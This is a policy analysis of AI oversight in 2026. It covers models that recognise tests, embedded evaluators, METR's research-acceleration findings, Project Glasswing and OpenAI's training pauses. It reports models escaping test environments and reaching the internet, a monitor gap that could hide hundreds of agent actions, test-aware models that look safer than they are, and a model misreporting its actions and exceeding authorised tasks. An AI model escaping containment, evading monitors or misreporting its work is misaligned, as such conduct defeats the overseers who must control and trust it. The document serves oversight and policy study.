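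A company may then rely on softer evidence, such as what its own staff think. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used them. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, asked questions that were too coarse, and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

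### Models that recognise a test

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has studied this with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this work showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do.

A model that recognises when it is being tested could look safer than it is. For example, if a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind, but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, testers would see it misbehave only 1% of the time. Running more tests of the same sort wouldn't help, because they would only measure that 1% more precisely.

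The problem is most serious for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests for dangerous skills are less affected, because a model that demonstrates a skill has it, whether or not it recognized the test. But a poor score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it held back, so a model's recognizing tests makes reassuring results less reliable, while alarming ones remain mostly reliable.

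Testers can partly avoid this problem by studying models doing real work, reading their written reasoning, or examining their internal processing. Records of real work are especially useful because the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. But the developer holds most of these records, including all those of its own staff using unreleased models, so a tester who receives a finished model a month before release will usually lack them.

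### Danger before release

The strongest objection to release rules is that a model can do serious harm before anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's prototype did so during a test in July. More reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions emerged every week or two from late August to mid-October, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

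A release rule also doesn't stop a company from using a model that failed its tests, or one it never plans to sell, to help build the next model.

Tests before release are still useful against misuse by outsiders, because most criminals can't use a model until its developer releases it or somebody steals it. Release also increases the number of users from thousands to many millions.

METR has tried assessing risks on a timetable that doesn't depend on releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, and METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies were using themselves. A regulator could repeat such an assessment every few months and avoid the rush before each launch.

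The main proposals differ in how early they would apply:

| Proposal | Earliest stage it covers | What it requires then |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Up to 30 days before release | Outside tests, voluntary at first |
| Amodei's June plan | Release | Tests that the government can use to block the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal deployment | Tests by government evaluators inside the company |
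| OpenAI's safety cases | Training | Written evidence that continuing a reinforcement learning run is safe |
| Amodei's November outline | Research and training | Outside evaluators, audits and limits on self-improvement |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Before training | Permission for medium-sized runs and a ban on large ones |

The June executive order, with its voluntary 30-day review, also belongs near the top of the table. Classified tests of a model's hacking ability determine whether the order covers it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so the government could overlook a model whose main danger is biological.

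To find out how well a model can attack computers, a company's testers have to remove some of the model's restraints and give it something to attack. Such rules can easily leave out these tests because people think of testing as a safety measure. Rules for this stage would need to cover how the test computers are isolated, access to the internet, and who can shut everything down. OpenAI has since made some of these changes itself. A safety case for a training run would be more useful if it also covered the tests developers run on the model during training.

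### What outside evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but not for it, could observe all these stages. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them in September, and both have started, on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Сизов reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

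OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four assessors with separate assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
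- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices but considers Goodfire's work closer to a contract job for OpenAI. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

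The details of three of the arrangements show how much depends on the contract:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
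| What the company can remove from a report | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |
| What the evaluators can say about the gaps | Whether they think a redaction was justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected their conclusions |

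Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's reports. It still had that right over an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

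The rule about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Transluce will study at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If the worst behaviour is in an unreleased model, the public won't learn about it from Transluce. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than nothing, but the committee isn't a regulator.

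Critics also object to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

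An employee with something embarrassing to report would probably stay silent under those rules. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reported that the restrictions might keep Apollo from answering its main questions.

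### The first findings

The most important result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3.

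Bot Mutiny reports that METR relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' capabilities. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but was very unsure of this.

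This finding concerns how fast a company works, not what any one model can do, so a test before release would not have produced it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed. He thinks the data from internal models rule that out.

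METR also checked what Anthropic had said about itself. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

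That review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. Waiting that long for outsiders to confirm an early warning leaves less time to act on it, particularly if AI research is accelerating.

Readers also have to take much of the case on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is reasonable, since details of how AI accelerates research could help rivals do the same. Reports based on deeper access may therefore be harder to check, because more of what the evaluators learn is secret.

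Before any of these findings, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models.

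METR's November reports show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but they are only a mild test of its independence. Amodei had been warning since September that AI progress was speeding up, so the main finding supported his argument. A much harder test would be a finding that gave Anthropic a reason to stop a training run or delay a profitable model.

### What an official tester would need

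Embedded evaluators work inside a company only with its permission. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the contract promises. Anthropic has been more generous with METR, but it could end METR's access and nobody could force it to restore it. An official tester would need a legal right to enter, to choose its own staff and questions, and to see unreleased models, training records and the company's own tests. It would also need to be able to speak to any employee in private, with legal protection for those who talk.

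Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners, who have much more power than METR but publish much less. The law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs, and their agencies can order it to change its practices, but they keep most of their findings confidential. METR can tell the public about its concerns, but it can't make Anthropic do anything. An official tester could warn the public and also get a company to change its practices if it published its conclusions and gave the full evidence to a regulator with the power to act.

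That regulator would need to be able to stop a training run, a test or a company's internal use of a model, because blocking the model's sale would be too late for dangers that arise before release. It would also need to work continuously, since a company can start using a new model internally at any time.

Somebody should check the official tester as well. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for which models the government examines and decide which models meet it. The federation wants existing government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers to assess the evidence independently. This would help find mistakes in classified tests, which outside researchers can't examine.

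Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are also no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That money could train many evaluators, but an official tester would need another source of funding to pay its staff if it wanted them to be independent of Anthropic.

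Congress could see the missing evidence sooner. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. He thinks the subpoena should cover METR's unredacted report. A committee could read the report in a closed session, so that Anthropic's competitors don't learn the details, and judge for itself whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

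## Does delay make AI safer?

Tests, licences and treaties all take time, which supporters of a slowdown count as a benefit. The extra time helps only if people use it before the next model arrives, such as by repairing insecure software, learning to control AI systems, passing laws or getting used to existing models. Two companies delayed models or training in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what such delays achieve.

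### What could people do with the time?

Programmers can repair software without waiting for a stronger model, because today's models already find flaws faster than people can deal with them. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws in important open-source projects but had enough people to check only about 6,000.

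Lawmakers don't need stronger models either, though a new one can strengthen the case for a law, as Mythos did for Amodei. They mostly need more time now, and a 30-day review makes little difference to a bill that may take two years to pass.

The public adjusts to AI mostly by using it. Delaying the next model gives schools and employers more time to work out what to do with the current ones, but withdrawing those would leave them nothing to practise on.

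It is harder to say whether delay helps alignment research. Altman and Pachocki argue that researchers will need AI's help to solve the problem, and some failures appear only in stronger models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, when staff tried it out, in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. Researchers with only older models might never have thought of those tests.

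But OpenAI only needed to have that model, not to sell it. Researchers can still study a company's newest model while its release is delayed, but a pause in training leaves them without the next one. That loss matters little while they still have plenty to learn from current models, as they clearly do. For example, OpenAI's newest model in September sometimes misreported its own actions, and researchers can work on that fault without a larger model. Eventually, though, they may need a stronger model to check that their methods still work. The method that Anthropic's agents found in April already failed to transfer cleanly to full-size models.

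### The head start with Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it did not plan a general release. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to use this one first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

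The large partners made quick progress. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by May 22, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of fixes into one release.

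Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fixed flaws much more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed only 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The gap between the vulnerabilities found and those maintainers had fixed remained large in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 (under 1%) were marked as fixed. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported 629 confirmed fixes out of 5,087 vulnerabilities (about 12%) in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*.

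Anthropic's percentage is probably the fairer measure, because the larger total includes many candidates that nobody has checked. Even so, confirmed fixes had increased by only about 19 a week since May. At that rate, maintainers would need more than four years for the other 4,458.

Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The public figures therefore understate what the programme achieved, by an amount outsiders can't determine.

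Companies can fix flaws faster than open-source maintainers because they are repairing their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source maintainers had confirmed less than a third as many in nearly eight months, so a shortage of people seems to have slowed repairs more than any shortage of powerful models.

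Anthropic widened access in stages while its rivals caught up. The dates below come partly from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers |
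| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, whose safeguards limit its use in risky areas, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 |
| July | OpenAI's models escape from a test and break into Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI concludes that its Astra models may have critical cyber capabilities |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models |
| November 5 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work |

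Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore lasted between three and seven months. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, but the comparison is rough because each company used its own tasks. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and at least one was quicker.

A rival's model helps attackers only if they can use it for attacks, and OpenAI also restricts its cyber models. The more important date is therefore when somebody publishes a model this capable without effective safeguards. By Hassabis's July estimate for open-source models, that could be as late as early 2028, nearly two years after Mythos was announced.

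### Do defenders gain or lose?

A head start helps the defenders who get it, but everyone else has to wait. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access in June, which is at most about 0.1% of that number. A hospital or small software company without access can reasonably complain that Anthropic is protecting the organisations that already have the best security teams.

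To see when the complaint is justified, suppose an organisation has 400 serious flaws and can fix 100 a month once it has a strong model. Each month that a flaw remains unfixed while attackers have an equally strong model counts as one "flaw-month".

| Who gets the model, and when | Flaw-months of exposure |
|---|---|
| The organisation and attackers get it on the same day | 800 |
| The organisation gets it six months before attackers | 0 |
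| The organisation waits six months and gets it on the same day as attackers | 800, but six months later |
| The organisation waits, and attackers get it two months earlier | 1,600 |

In this example, waiting harms an excluded organisation only if attackers get a comparable model first. Otherwise the organisation may benefit, because most organisations run software made by the partners and receive their fixes. But if a criminal group steals the model or finds one without safeguards elsewhere, the organisation is twice as exposed as it would have been if the model had been released to everybody immediately. The case for selected access is therefore good for a few months and weakens as rivals catch up. A developer should widen access before they catch up, as Anthropic partly did.

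Releasing a model to the public with its most dangerous uses restricted also reduces the conflict. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards limit what the public can do with it. Ordinary users get most of the benefits, and a hospital's security team, for example, can apply for the rest. The arrangement depends on safeguards that hold and on vetting that doesn't take months.

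Government-ordered delays can also cut off defenders. The Commerce Department's June order blocked access even for the vetted organisations that Anthropic had chosen for Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for some American ones with the government's approval. A rule for delaying releases should specify in advance which defenders keep access.

There is little direct evidence that the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck found 442 flaws in the main public catalogue whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have used only two of them. That is consistent with defenders fixing the flaws before attackers could use them, but attackers never use most published flaws.

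A fix also protects nobody until people install it. This autumn, OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. Anyone who looked could therefore see the corrected code for months, while ordinary users still ran the vulnerable version.

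### What OpenAI did with its pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually restored the work under tighter controls. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold was another reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

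During this time OpenAI's engineers isolated risky work more strictly and extended monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that some of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what actually drives its behavior.

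The safeguards did not prevent a research model from using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet in September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Reports at the time linked the pause to agents that had visited government websites, but OpenAI attributed it more specifically to the research model's internet access in *Managing frontier AI risk*, according to EconoTimes.

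The second escape shows that the August work had only partly succeeded. OpenAI's monitors detected the escape, whereas in July the company had reportedly taken days to discover what its agents had done. But the barriers still failed, about a month after OpenAI had announced stronger ones.

During the second pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Frontier models now train without live internet access. If one gets online, the system pauses the work automatically instead of waiting for staff to judge an alert. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

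Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In October METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer could then do about 83% as much of that work, and a year's worth would take more than 14 months. The two training pauses together lasted about 25 days. For monitored research limited by computing power, permanent monitoring would therefore cause more delay each year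 than both pauses combined.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It announced on September 28 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had got worse on two important safety tests. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond the task users had authorised (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*). These problems were good reasons for a delay, and OpenAI found them by testing the model before release.

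Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day. OpenAI's decision still spared its customers a model with known faults. But a company that delays can expect a competitor to launch something in the meantime, which may make its next decision harder. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

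### How large a jump could follow a pause?

If companies keep buying chips during a pause in training, they build up a compute overhang. When the pause ends, they could skip several model sizes at which people might have noticed a problem.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for frontier training runs was similar, at four to five times a year. Training methods also improve, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate used earlier. Researchers often combine the two as "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra compute. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it. Without a pause, a developer that trained a new model every six months would use about 3.5 times as much effective compute for each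 model as for the one before.

If task length kept growing at the rate Anthropic reports, the first model after the pause might handle tasks eight times as long as its predecessor could, with no model in between to learn from.

The jump would only return developers to where they would have been without the pause. An overhang can cancel the delay, but it doesn't by itself push AI further ahead. The added danger comes from the suddenness, and it depends on what the pause restricts:

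| During the one-year pause | Compute of the first run afterwards | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research continue | 4 times | 12 times |
| The stock of chips doubles once instead of twice | 2 times | 6 times |
| Nobody adds chips, but research continues | The same | 3 times |
| Nobody adds chips, and research and its results fall to a tenth | The same | 1.1 times |

The last two rows are slightly optimistic, because a developer could still make a run larger by extending it or using a bigger share of its chips.

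A gradual restart would also help. Suppose governments first allowed runs no larger than the last one before the pause, then doubled the limit every three months. Even if chip purchases and research had never stopped, the largest single step would be about threefold in effective compute instead of twelvefold. Developers would be using all their computing power again after a year, but they would have made two years of progress in that time, with less time to study each model. If the limit doubled every six months instead, the steps would come at the old pace and developers would stay a year behind what their chips allowed. This slower schedule is safer, but companies would have a stronger reason to break it. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold and did smaller ones first to check the model's behaviour.

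Customers would keep using AI chips during a pause. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). To start a huge training run on the day a pause ended, a developer would have to take computing power away from paying customers. That makes a sudden jump in capabilities less likely, though revenue from those customers would also pay for more chips.

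### If every developer stopped

The delays of 2026 are a poor test of the overhang. At fourfold growth a year, OpenAI's 11-day pause would have added only about 4% to the computing power available for its next training run. Anthropic's delay added nothing, because the company kept training while it withheld a model from the public.

A joint pause would also change the competitive pressure. OpenAI stopped while its rivals carried on, so each extra week threatened its position. If they had all stopped, OpenAI could have spent longer on repairs, but it might also have felt less urgency. Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies in September, and Siddiqui reports that agreement might be difficult.

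In cybersecurity, a joint pause would mainly slow the improvement of attackers' tools while programmers caught up on repairs. But at the recent rate of 19 fixes a week, open-source maintainers would in a year repair only about 1,000 more of the flaws Anthropic has reported, less than a quarter of those still open. Paying more people to check and repair software would make that year far more useful. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also plans to give maintainers less time to fix serious flaws before it publishes the details, cutting the usual wait from 90 days to 30 in January 2027.

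OpenAI's pauses served their purpose because the engineers had specific problems to fix, such as a configuration error or a gap in monitoring, and could restart once they had fixed them. Alignment researchers have no comparable list. They might make real progress in a year of studying why models deceive people or exceed their instructions, but an 11-day pause in which a company repaired its computer networks is almost no evidence of how much progress to expect.
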